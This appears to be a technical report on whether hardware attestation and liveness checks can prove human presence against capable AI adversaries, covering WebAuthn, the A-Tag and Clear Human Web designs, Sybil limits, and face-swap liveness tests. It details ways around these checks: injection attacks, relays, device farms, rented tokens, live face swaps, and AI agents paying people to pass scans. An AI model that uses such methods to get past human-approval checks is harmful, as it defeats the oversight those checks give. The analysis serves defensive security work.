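# Can hardware attestation of human presence survive capable AI adversaries?

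## What a proof of human presence claims

Hardware attestation of human presence shows a remote computer that a living person is at a device. A chip inside a phone, camera or security key (a small token that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone) signs a message after someone touches the device, looks into it or takes a picture with it. This message, called an attestation, is a statement about the device or something that happened on it, signed with a cryptographic key that the chip holds. Websites can use attestations to decide who may open an account. The same method can make an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, wait until a person approves its next step.

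Older checks relied on puzzles that their designers expected people to solve and programs to fail. A CAPTCHA, for example, might ask the user to pick out the traffic lights in a photograph. *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* (Meunier, May 2021) gives an average time of 32 seconds for each one. The article announced an experiment by the web-security company Cloudflare, which replaced the puzzle with a touch of a security key and cut the time to five seconds.

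Programs can now solve these puzzles. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a solver that passes every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs, and reports that more than 53% of web traffic in 2025 was automated. Puzzles test an ability that software can acquire. A hardware check instead tests possession of a secret stored in a chip, so an attacker has to obtain a real chip or fool the parts around it.

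### One proof from start to finish

Suppose someone opens an account on a shopping site using their phone's face scan. The browser and phone follow *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard usually called WebAuthn, published by W3C, the consortium that sets the web's technical rules. The site's server first sends the phone a challenge, which is a fresh random number, 32 bytes long in W3C's sample code. The phone's answer must contain that number, so nobody can reuse an answer recorded during an earlier visit.

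The phone then turns on its camera, and software compares the face with the one its owner stored. This is user verification, a local check by PIN, fingerprint or face that the person is the one enrolled on the device. A printed photo of the owner might also match, so the phone runs a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor at that moment. Testers measure two error rates for this check. The APCER is the share of attacks it wrongly accepts, and the BPCER is the share of genuine people it wrongly rejects. Adjusting the check to lower one rate usually raises the other.

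If the face passes, the phone's secure hardware creates a new pair of keys for this site. Secure hardware is a chip, or a protected part of one, that keeps keys from being copied and signs only under set conditions. The private key stays inside it, and anyone can use the public key to check what the private key has signed. The signed answer covers the challenge, the site's web address, and flags that record whether the phone detected a user and verified one. Cloudflare's *More devices, fewer CAPTCHAs, happier users* explains that the face data never leaves the phone.

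The answer now goes to the verifier, the site or service that checks an attestation and decides what to allow. Checking the signature against the new public key is easy, but it shows only that the sender holds the matching private key, and an ordinary program could hold one too. The verifier must therefore also check who vouches for the chip. Manufacturers sign a certificate for the attestation key in each device, and Meunier describes how the verifier follows a chain of certificates, each signed by the one above it, up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier has already chosen to trust. Cloudflare could vet the roots by hand because there were so few.

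At later logins, the server only needs to check a new signature against the public key it stored. It learns about the chip only at enrolment, and many sites never ask for an attestation then. This matters because the W3C standard allows an authenticator, the component that holds the keys, to be plain software or to keep its keys on a remote server. The standard also lets a browser register a key without any touch if the user agreed earlier. To check for a real chip and a real gesture, a verifier has to require the attestation and read the flags.

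The signature proves, as firmly as the mathematics allows, that a particular chip signed particular bytes. What those bytes state about a person is only as reliable as the camera and software that supplied it.

### Five claims

People who see a check succeed tend to infer five separate claims: that the device is genuine, that a live person is there, that it is a particular person, that this person is counted only once, and that they understood and approved this action. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an attacker can make one false while the others stay true.

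The certificate chain provides evidence that the device is genuine. Cloudflare describes what it receives from a security key as proof that the manufacturer made that key, and wants to learn nothing more. That proof does not show who or what is using the key, so DiResta warns in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that hardware attestation does not prove humanness by itself.

The weakest evidence that a live person is present comes from a test of user presence, which detects that someone touched or otherwise acted on the device but does not identify them. W3C defines the result as yes or no. Meunier concedes that a drinking bird, a toy that repeatedly dips its beak, could press the sensor and pass. A liveness check looks for signs such as anatomical features or involuntary reactions, so it offers stronger evidence to the extent that its software is good.

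User verification supports the claim that a particular person is present, but W3C limits what a site can infer from it. After two or more verified sessions with the same key, a site may conclude that the same user performed them. The site still doesn't learn who that user is, and "the same user" may be several people, since a family can enrol several fingerprints on one tablet or share its PIN.

None of the proofs described so far shows whether two accounts belong to the same person. One person can own three phones and open an account with each, and WebAuthn deliberately keeps sites from discovering keys that belong to other sites. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has not already enrolled. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this purpose that shows its holder is a person without naming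 them. An issuer, perhaps a tax authority, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service and keeps the same one whenever they return to that service. A forum can therefore spot a second sign-up by the same holder, but two forums cannot work out that they share a member, even with the issuer's help. The limit applies per issuer, so a person who enrols with two issuers holds two credentials.

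Approval is the hardest claim to support. W3C defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and then notes that a physical gesture often stands in for it. A touch can show that someone acted, but not that they read the screen or that the screen was truthful. Action binding closes part of this gap by tying a proof of presence to one specific document, payment or command. Without it, a face scan at login may cover everything that happens later in the session, including orders that a program places while its owner is away. Action binding still cannot show that the person understood what they approved, a limit that *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) acknowledges in its own design for signing single files.

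The table applies the five claims to four common proofs.

| Proof | Device is genuine | Live person is there | It is this person | Counted only once | Understood and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-key touch | Yes, with attestation | Weakly: something touched it | No | No | No, only a gesture |
| Phone face unlock | Yes, with attestation | Yes, if the liveness check holds | The enrolled user, without a name | No | No, only a gesture |
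| Signed photograph | Yes, the camera | No | No | No | No |
| Iris-based personhood credential | The scanner, at enrolment | At enrolment | At enrolment | Yes, per issuer | No |

The photograph scores lowest because its signature can show only that a certain camera produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. DiResta makes the general point that such credentials authenticate content, not the person behind it.

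A person's iris is scanned once, but the resulting credential is used for years, on a phone that may change hands. *BioBind* (2026) separates the scan from later use in World ID, the best-known credential of this type, where an optional later face check runs on the user's own phone. A service could ask for a personhood credential, a fresh face scan and a signature over the exact payment. It would then have evidence for four of the claims, but only a gesture to support the last.

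### Six ways to defeat a claim

The *Glossary* for the current digital identity guidelines from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes two attacks on biometric checks. One is a presentation attack, in which someone shows the sensor something false, such as a photo, a mask or a screen. A teenager who holds a printed picture of a parent up to the parent's phone is attempting one. If it works, it defeats the claim that a live person is there, and therefore also the claim that a particular person is there.

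An injection attack achieves the same result by replacing the sensor's data before it reaches the check. For example, an employee might feed last week's recording into a video call in place of the live webcam picture. Nothing fake is in front of the camera, so a better lens or mask test may not help. The defence has to protect the path between the sensor and the software.

Signed photographs have their own weakness, the analog hole, in which a genuine sensor accurately records a copy or display instead of the real thing. If someone points a signing camera at a picture on a laptop screen, the new file carries a valid signature from a genuine device, even though the person in the picture was not in front of the lens.

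A relay passes a challenge to a real person or device elsewhere and returns the genuine answer, so the answer doesn't prove that a live person is where the challenge was issued. For example, an employee who claims to be working from home but is at the beach can phone his flatmate to press the button whenever his office laptop asks for a touch. WebAuthn stops one kind of relay. Its signature covers the site's address, so a fake copy of a bank's website cannot trick a visitor into giving an answer that works at the real bank. It does not stop a willing helper from answering the real bank's request.

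A device farm, in which one operator runs many real phones or computers, defeats any attempt to count people by counting devices. For example, a restaurant owner might keep a shelf of old handsets and post a five-star review from each. Google offers app makers a check that a phone is genuine, and a farm's phones can pass it because they are genuine. Device farms are one way to carry out what security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

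In the last attack, a paid human passes every check honestly and hands the result to somebody else. For example, a student verifies an account with her own face and rents it to a stranger by the month. The device is genuine, she was present, and she is counted only once, but the rental defeats the claim that she understood and approved what the account goes on to do. It also lets one customer with enough money collect the accounts of many students. Porcelli shows that cryptography does not detect this in a privacy-preserving design because a rented proof looks exactly like one that its owner lent to a helpful program.

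### What a capable AI adversary can do

People carried out all of these attacks before AI could help. In this report, a capable AI adversary is software that imitates faces in real time, operates browsers, finds security flaws and hires people, or a person who directs such software.

DiResta describes video and voice filters that already let a caller appear as someone else in real time. A false image can therefore turn its head when a check asks the user to, which matters for both presentation and injection attacks. The evidence on browsers is more mixed. Porcelli cites tests of seven puzzle-solving services and six AI agents in which challenge-based defences were broadly ineffective. Agents still failed where a site required a realistic interface and a plausible trace of actions, although one adaptive solver recovered from each new defence within months.

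AI's ability to find flaws threatens the cryptography behind proofs of human presence, which had looked like their safest layer. Adler and colleagues (2024) based their case on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies' unreleased models had separately helped to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the signatures in phones and security keys are affected. W3C's sample code accepts three signature algorithms, all older than the new standards. The 2024 assumption about cryptography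 now holds only for systems that use unaffected algorithms.

The other assumption, that AI cannot pass as a person offline, still holds literally, but an agent can get around it by paying someone to stand before a scanner. DiResta describes agents that acquire phone numbers and assign tasks to people through an online marketplace.

### What "survive" could mean

Whether such checks survive depends on the standard they have to meet, and people who disagree about them often have different standards in mind.

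The strictest meaning of "survive" is that the check stops every attack. Hardware presence checks have never met this standard, so under this definition the answer is no, even without better AI. The drinking bird could in theory pass Cloudflare's scheme on the day it launched, and no chip prevents people from renting out their own touch.

A looser standard is that the check keeps attacks expensive. After an outside test got past its scheme, Cloudflare argued that the scheme still "raises the cost of an attack" compared with a CAPTCHA. Meunier applied the same reasoning to the bird, which can press no faster than the key can produce attestations. The keys that Cloudflare then trusted produced them more slowly than professional puzzle-solvers work. However, this argument covers only one bird and one key. An operator with a hundred keys gets a hundred times the rate, so the protection depends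 on how the price of each additional key or person compares with what an account is worth to the attacker.

The remaining possibility is that the check limits how many identities one party gets. Adler and colleagues argue that bad actors will obtain some credentials but struggle to gather many, and that a service can cap what each credential does. Porcelli quantifies the limit. If an issuer grants each person *k* proofs per period, a person who rents theirs out can sell at most *k* appearances on any one site in that period. This bound holds only if a person cannot enrol twice with the issuer under different pseudonyms. The European identity wallets that Porcelli builds on do not yet enforce this, because a user can delete one pseudonym and obtain another.

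These standards suit different decisions. A limit on identities protects a forum well, because the forum still works with one rented account among a thousand real ones. It would not protect a company whose AI agent sends a large payment after a careless or purchased approval, because one such approval is enough to lose the money.

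## What the cryptographic designs prove and assume

Two designs from November 2026 address these two decisions separately. A-Tag, by Gharib and colleagues at Aerendir Mobile, requires a live person each time a phone signs a file, which is the protection a payment needs. The Clear Human Web, by Porcelli, limits how many visitors one person can appear to be on a website, which is what a forum needs. Each design comes with a mathematical argument, and most of what could go wrong is in the argument's assumptions.

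### How A-Tag signs a file

An app can ask a phone's secure hardware to sign a document while nobody is near the phone. Malware can do the same, and the signature looks no different. A-Tag therefore requires a liveness check before the key can sign. The check reads the phone's motion sensors for one second and looks for the tiny involuntary muscle movements of a person holding the phone.

The app registers once per installation. It draws two random numbers, a 256-bit identifier and a 128-bit nonce (a number used only once), and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The authenticator component then runs the liveness check. If the check succeeds, the secure hardware creates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, sets a counter to zero, and signs a message containing the fingerprints, the counter and *pk*. The app sends *pk* and the hardware's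 attestation to A-Tag's server. The server confirms that the key is in real secure hardware and adds *pk* to a log that allows additions but no deletions. The server also periodically posts a commitment to the whole log on a public ledger, so outsiders can notice if it shows different versions to different people.

Suppose a lawyer now wants to tag a contract *f*. The app computes the fingerprint *h* = H(*f*) and sends it to the authenticator, which accepts at most ten requests a minute and runs a liveness check for each. If the check succeeds, the chip raises its counter by one and signs *h* together with the identifier's fingerprint, a presence flag and the counter. The signed data and the signature σ make up the tag. Tagging takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading the sensors.

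Anyone who receives the contract and the tag can verify them. The verifier recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one, fetches *pk* from the server, confirms that the log still lists the key as valid, and checks σ. If someone has moved a comma in the contract, the fingerprints differ and the tag fails. The tag carries no trustworthy date, so a tag from March still verifies in December unless someone has revoked the key. The paper's list of attacks describes verifiers rejecting stale counters, but its verification procedure does not check the counter.

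### What the proof covers

Gharib and colleagues call their central guarantee "liveness-gated unforgeability". In words, nobody can produce a valid signature except through a signing routine that runs a fresh liveness check every time. The formal version is a game between a challenger and an attacker 𝒜. The challenger creates (*sk*, *pk*) and gives 𝒜 access to a black box that stands for the phone's signing routine. When 𝒜 submits a message *x*, the box computes

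*b* ← Liveness(), then returns Sign(*sk*, *x*) if *b* = 1 and nothing if *b* = 0.

The attacker wins by producing a pair (*x*\*, σ\*) for which Verify(*pk*, *x*\*, σ\*) = 1 and which the box never returned. The scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power satisfies

Pr[𝒜 wins] ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is the security parameter, which sets the key length, and ε(λ) shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as λ grows.

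The security game does not count fooling the liveness check as a win for the attacker, because it treats the resulting signature from the box as properly issued. A phone whose liveness check always returned "human" would still meet the definition. The main theorem has the same limit. It shows that anyone able to forge a tag could also break the underlying signature scheme, and its proof does not involve the liveness check.

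A separate lemma states that a valid tag implies a fresh check with the result "human", "except with the module's error probability". The cryptographic error is negligible by design, so a tag's reliability depends on the module's error, which has to be measured.

The proofs also assume that several components can be trusted, including the software. Gharib and colleagues assume that no attacker can alter or bypass the authenticator or the liveness check, and they state that the authenticator, not the chip, enforces the liveness rule. The chip would sign for a tampered authenticator, so the guarantee depends on that assumption. Yet they attribute enforcement to the chip in the proof of the lemma, and their overview places everything on the phone except the chip in an "untrusted or partially trusted environment".

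A-Tag also assumes that an attacker can shake the phone but cannot replace the sensor's readings with other data before they reach the check. This excludes injection attacks by definition, so A-Tag offers no evidence about them. It further assumes that the chip protects its keys and signs correctly, and that the server honestly reports which keys are still valid.

The remaining assumption is that nobody can forge the signatures. Such an assumption can fail without warning. According to Anthropic's joint statement with OpenAI, the weaknesses that the companies' models found are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. If they affect the algorithm a phone uses, A-Tag's theorem is still valid but gives no protection, because its assumption is false. The theorem holds for any signature scheme that meets the assumption, so a newer algorithm could replace an older one, but phones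 already in use can only sign with algorithms that their chips support.

Gharib and colleagues acknowledge that a tag does not identify the person holding the phone, show that this person read the file, or rule out that a program produced it. A lawyer could tag forty contracts without opening any of them, and all forty tags would be valid.

### Nine errors in 61,000 attempts

A-Tag reports that its liveness component wrongly accepted 0.015% of 61,000 attempts on Android and none of 40,000 on iOS. It cites an anonymous preprint for these figures, which also appear in *A-Live*, a June 2026 paper by Gharib, Burns and Zizi, so the same people built the component, measured its error rates and then built A-Tag on top of it.

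Automated scripts ran on phones and tablets in commercial device farms, with 1,000 sessions on each of 61 Android models and 40 Apple models. The Android devices produced nine false acceptances. The check also rejected 13 of 3,000 sessions by real Android users and 8 of 2,500 by real Apple users, less than 0.5 percent in each case.

A test with no errors only puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, or 0.000075 for 40,000 attempts. The Apple result is therefore compatible with about one error in every 13,000 attempts, half the rate on Android. This bound assumes that the attempts were independent, but a thousand runs of one script on one model, under identical settings, may come close to repeating a single experiment. If only the 40 models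 count as independent, the bound rises to about 7%.

Both figures also cover only one attack, a script running on a phone that nobody is holding. Gharib and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out deliberate imitation of human movement. They built a motorised mount to test such imitation and report that the check rejected every attempt, but they do not give the number of attempts, so the result sets no upper bound on the success rate of such imitation.

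The share of tags with no person behind them depends on how often programs try, as well as on the false-acceptance rate. Suppose real users request 1,000 tags and scripts request a million. At the Android rates, the check would pass about 996 of the real requests and 150 of the scripted ones, so about 13% of the tags would be false. The limit of ten requests a minute slows a single phone, but a device farm can make more requests by using many phones.

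### How the Clear Human Web counts visitors

Porcelli's design relies on state-issued identity instead of a sensor. EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, a phone app for official credentials, by December 2026. The wallet contains the holder's person identification data (PID), a state record that must be unique to that person within the country. Porcelli uses the PID to supply anonymous tokens, each showing a website that some person vouches for the visitor.

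Once per epoch, a fixed period such as a month, the person's browser contacts an issuer. The issuer verifies the PID through the wallet and receives a pseudonym that the wallet generated for that issuer. It then signs at most *k* tokens and records only the pseudonym and the number of refills. When the person visits a participating site, a gate in front of it asks for a token. The gate opens a session if the signature is valid and it has not seen the token before.

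The issuer must not be able to recognise its tokens later, so it signs them without seeing them, using the blind signatures that David Chaum devised for electronic payments in the 1980s. In the simplest form, the issuer has a modulus *n*, a public exponent *v* and a private exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *v* and then *d*, modulo *n*, gives back the original number. The browser picks a random token *t* and a random mask *r*, and sends *t·r*ᵛ. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns *t*ᵈ·*r*. The browser divides by *r* to get *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the issuer never saw.

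The limit on visitors follows from counting tokens. Let *N*(*p*, *s*, *e*) be the number of distinct visitors that person *p* can be on site *s* during epoch *e*, and let *I*ₛ be the set of issuers that the site accepts. Every session uses up one token that the gate has not seen. The gate takes tokens only from issuers in *I*ₛ, and only under their keys for the current epoch. Issuer *i* signs at most *k*ᵢ tokens per pseudonym in an epoch, and old tokens expire with the old key. A person can therefore open no more sessions than the accepted issuers have signed tokens for:

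*N*(*p*, *s*, *e*) ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ, summed over all *i* in *I*ₛ.

If a newspaper accepts two issuers, one with *k* = 10 and the other with *k* = 5, a single reader and any programs reading on her behalf can together appear as at most 10 + 5 = 15 visitors per epoch. If the newspaper also limits each session to 100 pages an hour and ends it after two hours, they can fetch at most 15 × 100 × 2 = 3,000 pages per epoch.

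The bound applies per site because each gate keeps its own list of spent tokens. A dishonest browser could spend the same fifteen tokens at a second newspaper, but the two newspapers could then link the visits by comparing tokens.

### Two conditions, one of them unmet

Porcelli's bound holds if every accepted issuer is honest and each person enrols with each issuer under a single pseudonym. An issuer that signs without checking or counting breaks the bound at every site that trusts it. The remedy is to remove it from the public list of issuers, which makes its tokens useless. Nobody has yet settled who should keep that list or how quickly such an issuer should be removed.

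Today's wallets do not meet the condition on pseudonyms, because a user can replace a pseudonym or, under the current European concept, hold several at one issuer. The user only has to show the PID again to get a new pseudonym, which comes with a new allowance. A reader with three pseudonyms at each of the two issuers could appear to the newspaper as 45 visitors instead of 15. She could also use more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

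The issuer could instead count PIDs, since it sees the same credential at every refill. This works only if the issuer can recognise the credential, a privacy weakness that planned wallets would remove by using many copies, each shown only once. Porcelli prefers a pseudonym that the wallet can create only once per person and issuer. The European framework documents still require such a pseudonym, and cryptographers have published ways to build it, but the current concept does not support it.

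### Why someone has to do the counting

Both conditions depend on an authority, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that this is unavoidable. The paper considers a network of computers that know one another only through messages. Without an authority, a computer can judge whether two names belong to two different machines only by setting tasks that one machine could not do alone, or by relying on other computers that have done so.

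Douceur proved four limits on this approach. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If the tests are not simultaneous, even a weak attacker can pass them one after another and gain any number of identities. If *q* vouchers suffice for admission, *q* colluding members can admit an unlimited number of fictitious ones. Under the same rule, if honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with resources for one identity can obtain as many as the number of honest members divided by *q*, which is 20 with 1,000 honest members and 50 vouchers.

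This result explains why puzzles fail as a way to count people once software can solve them. The attacker's ρ then depends on its computing budget. Tests of human attention look better, because people have roughly equal amounts of it, but everyone would have to take them at the same time. The personhood network Idena tested its members simultaneously, but *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood (2024)* describes how operators still gained control of many accounts by paying the people behind them. Douceur also remarked that systems which bind machines to keys in their hardware still depend on a trusted agency. For attested phones, that agency is the manufacturer, which keeps count of phones rather than people.

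Relying on an authority creates its own risks, which Adler and colleagues try to balance in their design for personhood credentials. If credentials are unlimited, one party can pose as many people. If a single worldwide issuer gives each person one credential, services can count people, but the issuer holds everyone's data and can shut anyone out. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, with each person able to hold one credential from each. If there are four issuers and a service allows three accounts per credential, one person can have at most twelve accounts there, a limit of the same form as Porcelli's sum. The design also requires credentials to expire or holders to re-authenticate regularly, because the enrolment check becomes weaker evidence as time passes and credentials change hands.

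*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal treatment. It defines security using an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that does exactly what the designers want and leaks nothing else. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that would be impossible against the imaginary party. In this framework, trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, and individuals issue relationship credentials to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world contact.

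This division of labour fits Douceur's result, since colluding friends can invent any number of new friends but cannot make an authority issue them credentials. The authority need not be a state. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* names companies, universities and communities as issuers, each confirming uniqueness among its own members. Someone with an employer, a university and a club could therefore hold three credentials. The cryptography guarantees that each issuer's count stays intact and private, but a site still has to decide which issuers' counts to accept.

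Similar work supplies a missing part of Porcelli's plan. *SyRA*, a signature scheme, turns an existing identity into a secret key. The key's owner can use it to make one credential for each context, and nobody can link the credentials across contexts. If the wallet included a scheme like this, each person would have one stable pseudonym per site, *k* would fall to 1, and the plan could work without the issuer.

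### A renter who follows the rules

Even a perfect count does not show who uses each place, because a token does not certify that its owner is the one reading. Porcelli treats the renter, a person who sells her own tokens, as one of seven adversaries, and finds that a sale passes every check. The scheme requires a person with a PID to vouch for every visit, and the seller has one. It also allows a person to let a program act within her allowance, and the buyer's program does so.

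The privacy protections also keep anyone from punishing the seller. The issuer sees her refills but not where she spends the tokens. The site can end a misbehaving visitor's session, but without a pseudonym it can't refuse the next token from the same person. Only the quantity limit remains. With *k* = 1, she can't sell a place on a site without giving up her own for that epoch.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough (2026)* argues that the guarantees of schemes that limit how much each person can participate, including World ID, hold only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credential, or use an automated agent to generate it.

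### Relays, and making helpers pay

Security researchers encountered a version of this problem decades ago in contactless cards. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) distinguishes three frauds against a reader that checks whether a card is nearby. In distance fraud, the card's owner lies about where the card is. In mafia fraud, an intruder relays messages between the reader and a distant card without the owner's knowledge. In terrorist fraud, the owner cooperates with the intruder.

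Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed distance bounding as a defence. The reader sends quick challenges and times the answers. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives after time *t*, excluding the card's processing time, comes from at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. One microsecond corresponds to 150 metres. A relay to another city adds a delay that the reader can notice. Implementation proved difficult. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) found no existing protocol that was lightweight and resisted both kinds of fraud.

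Distance bounding suits a door lock, or a security key that touches a laptop. It offers little to a website, whose visitors may legitimately be on another continent. An answer within 40 milliseconds shows only that the responder is within 6,000 kilometres. The method also locates a chip, not a person. Gharib and colleagues include relays in their threat model but not in their list of attacks. A paid helper holding the phone would pass A-Tag's check, which does not identify the holder.

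An owner who cooperates with the intruder remains the hard case. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) defines terrorist fraud as help that gives the intruder no advantage in future attacks. The owner assists once and keeps the key, as someone renting out access does. This suggests designing the protocol so that nobody can help an intruder without giving away something useful in later attacks.

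Durak, Marco and Talayhan (2024), in *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding*, tied each token to an "insurance secret", something valuable to its owner that a user must know to redeem the token. A seller would have to reveal the secret to the buyer, and presumably would not. Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, pointed out that the seller can instead stay online and help with the redemption without revealing the secret. They closed this gap with a protocol in which any such help lets the buyer steal the secret undetected, making it as risky as handing the secret over.

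This deters a seller only if the secret is worth more to her than the rent and she distrusts the buyer, and both conditions lie outside the protocol. A sister who lends her tokens to her brother has little to fear. The threat also fails if one operator already controls both sides, for example by enrolling people who never handle their own keys. The guarantee ends at redemption, so a seller can open an account herself and then hand it over. Adler and colleagues expect this practice to grow into "authentication farms" wherever a credential has no usage limit. Porcelli adds that the protocol would need a new cryptographic component in the wallet before it could work with the Clear Human Web.

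### What no signature can show

All these designs share a limit that better cryptography cannot remove. A verifier computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), and the result depends only on the key, the message and the signature. If a device signs the same message in two different situations, the verifier cannot tell the situations apart.

A signing camera can get the same readings from a street and from a good enough display of it, a problem known as the analog hole. Designers can add a depth or location reading to the signed message, which helps when the display differs from the real street in depth or location. The signature still covers only measurements, so it is evidence that the scene was real only to the extent that those measurements are hard to imitate.

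Freedom of action is even harder to prove. Suppose a woman approves one bank transfer because she wants to and another because a man beside her is threatening her. Both times her hand holds the phone, the liveness check passes and the chip signs the payment. A-Tag would not preserve even indirect traces of the threat, such as an unsteady grip, because to protect privacy the tag contains only the outcome of the check and none of the sensor data. Bribery is harder still to detect, since a willing seller may differ from other users only in her reason for acting, which no sensor in the phone measures.

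## Laboratory tests of liveness checks

A-Tag's proof depends on the error rate of its liveness check, which has to be measured. The same is true of every proof of presence that uses a face scan. Universities and government laboratories have measured this rate for face checks, with results ranging from products that stopped every attack to one that let most of them through.

### How a face check decides

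A passive check examines a photo or video for signs of a fake, such as unnatural texture or a seam where one face joins another. The user doesn't have to do anything special.

An active check asks the user to perform randomly chosen actions, such as turning their head, smiling or covering one eye, so an attacker can't prepare a recording that fits them. But a live face swap, software that replaces a face while the video is running, copies the movements of the person using it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this weakness against commercial services in *Seeing is Living?* (2022), as Firc, Drtil and colleagues recount in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). Newer active checks therefore ask for gestures that can disrupt the swap, such as an extreme pose or a hand across the face, and a passive detector picks up the resulting flaws in the picture.

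Both kinds of check produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold *T* above which the check rejects the user. With *N* genuine samples and *P* attacks, and higher scores meaning "more likely an attack",

BPCER(*T*) = (genuine samples scoring *T* or more) / *N*

APCER(*T*) = (attacks scoring less than *T*) / *P*.

A vendor can improve either rate by moving *T*, but doing so worsens the other, so careful testers fix one rate and report the other.

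Researchers also use the AUC (area under the curve), which measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every attack scores above every genuine session. The AUC is a good way to compare detectors, but a bank can't use it to work out how many customers it will turn away, because that depends on the threshold.

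### Face swaps in Brno

Firc and colleagues tested which gestures help against current face swaps. At Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions in front of a webcam. Each volunteer appeared six times as themselves and twelve times with another person's face. The swaps used 24 borrowed faces in all and two publicly available tools. One tool needs a model trained in advance on the borrowed face, and the other works from a few photographs. The altered video replaced the webcam feed to the verifier, so these were injection attacks.

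In every session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five, six or nine random actions. The frames were scored by a passive detector that had not been trained on output from either tool. Its AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 averaged over the gestures. Pairing each of the 36 genuine sessions with each of the 72 attack sessions gives 2,592 pairs, so the number of pairs the detector ranked in the wrong order fell from about 316 to about 31. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in AUC is 0.032 to 0.161, so the gesture phase very likely helped detection for these six people, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

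Some of that gain may come from having more video. The score for the gesture phase averages at least five separate stretches of footage, against one stretch of two seconds for holding still, and the study did not include a longer still recording for comparison. No type of gesture reached 0.988 by itself, as these AUC values show:

| What the user did | Tool with a trained model | Tool using photographs |
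|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Against the photograph-based tool, detection was worse when users put a hand over one eye than when they sat still. This is probably because the tool can leave a hand in front of the face untouched, so the swap does not break around it. Firc and colleagues never ran the tool without that feature, so they could not confirm the explanation. The result could also be chance, since it was the only one of eight comparisons whose confidence interval excluded zero. Still, an earlier study using tools from 2022 had reported that covering the face was effective.

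Genuine users also responded faster, taking a median of 3.1 seconds to complete an action, against 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two tools. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. Part of the tools' delay is processing time, so a faster computer might reduce it.

The complete system, which combined the detectors with a time limit on every gesture, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Because these counts are small, the true APCER could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 9.7%, and the true BPCER from 3% to 26%. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because they treat the sessions as independent although each volunteer appears in eighteen of them. The researchers also discarded sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many there were. A real service would count a genuine customer who ran out of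 time as rejected, so the BPCER in use could be higher.

### When most rejected people are genuine

Suppose a bank runs this system on 10,000 sessions, of which 1% are attacks. The check rejects 97 of the 100 attacks. It also rejects 11.1% of the 9,900 genuine sessions, or 1,099. Only 97 of the 1,196 rejected sessions, or 8%, are attacks.

In general, if a share π of sessions are attacks, the share of rejections that are attacks is

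π(1 − APCER) / [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π) BPCER].

The figure drops below 1% if attacks make up one session in a thousand and rises to 69% if they make up one in five, even though the check is the same. When attacks are rare, the chance that a rejected session is an attack depends far more on the BPCER than on the APCER. In the bank's 10,000 sessions, halving the APCER would catch one or two more attackers, while halving the BPCER would spare about 550 customers a false rejection.

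False rejections affect security as well as convenience, because a bank that turns away 1,099 customers to stop 97 fraudsters has a strong reason to loosen the threshold or let rejected users in through an easier route.

### Tests by NIST

Commercial products might do better than a university prototype, and the US government has tested many of them. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) covers 82 passive algorithms that 45 developers submitted to NIST. NIST ran them on about 21,000 genuine samples and 20,000 attacks of nine types, mostly still photographs, which it had withheld from the developers. It counted any failure to process an image as a rejection.

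Ngan and colleagues measured how many impersonation attempts each algorithm missed at a BPCER of 1%. Four algorithms caught every attack in which a person held up a printed photo or a tablet. In those pictures the camera could usually see the edges of the photo and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in until the edges and hands were out of view, every algorithm did worse. The best then missed 0.5%, and one of the four that had been perfect dropped out of the top ten, which means it missed roughly 6% or more. Some algorithms had apparently learned to detect the attacks by the objects around the fake face.

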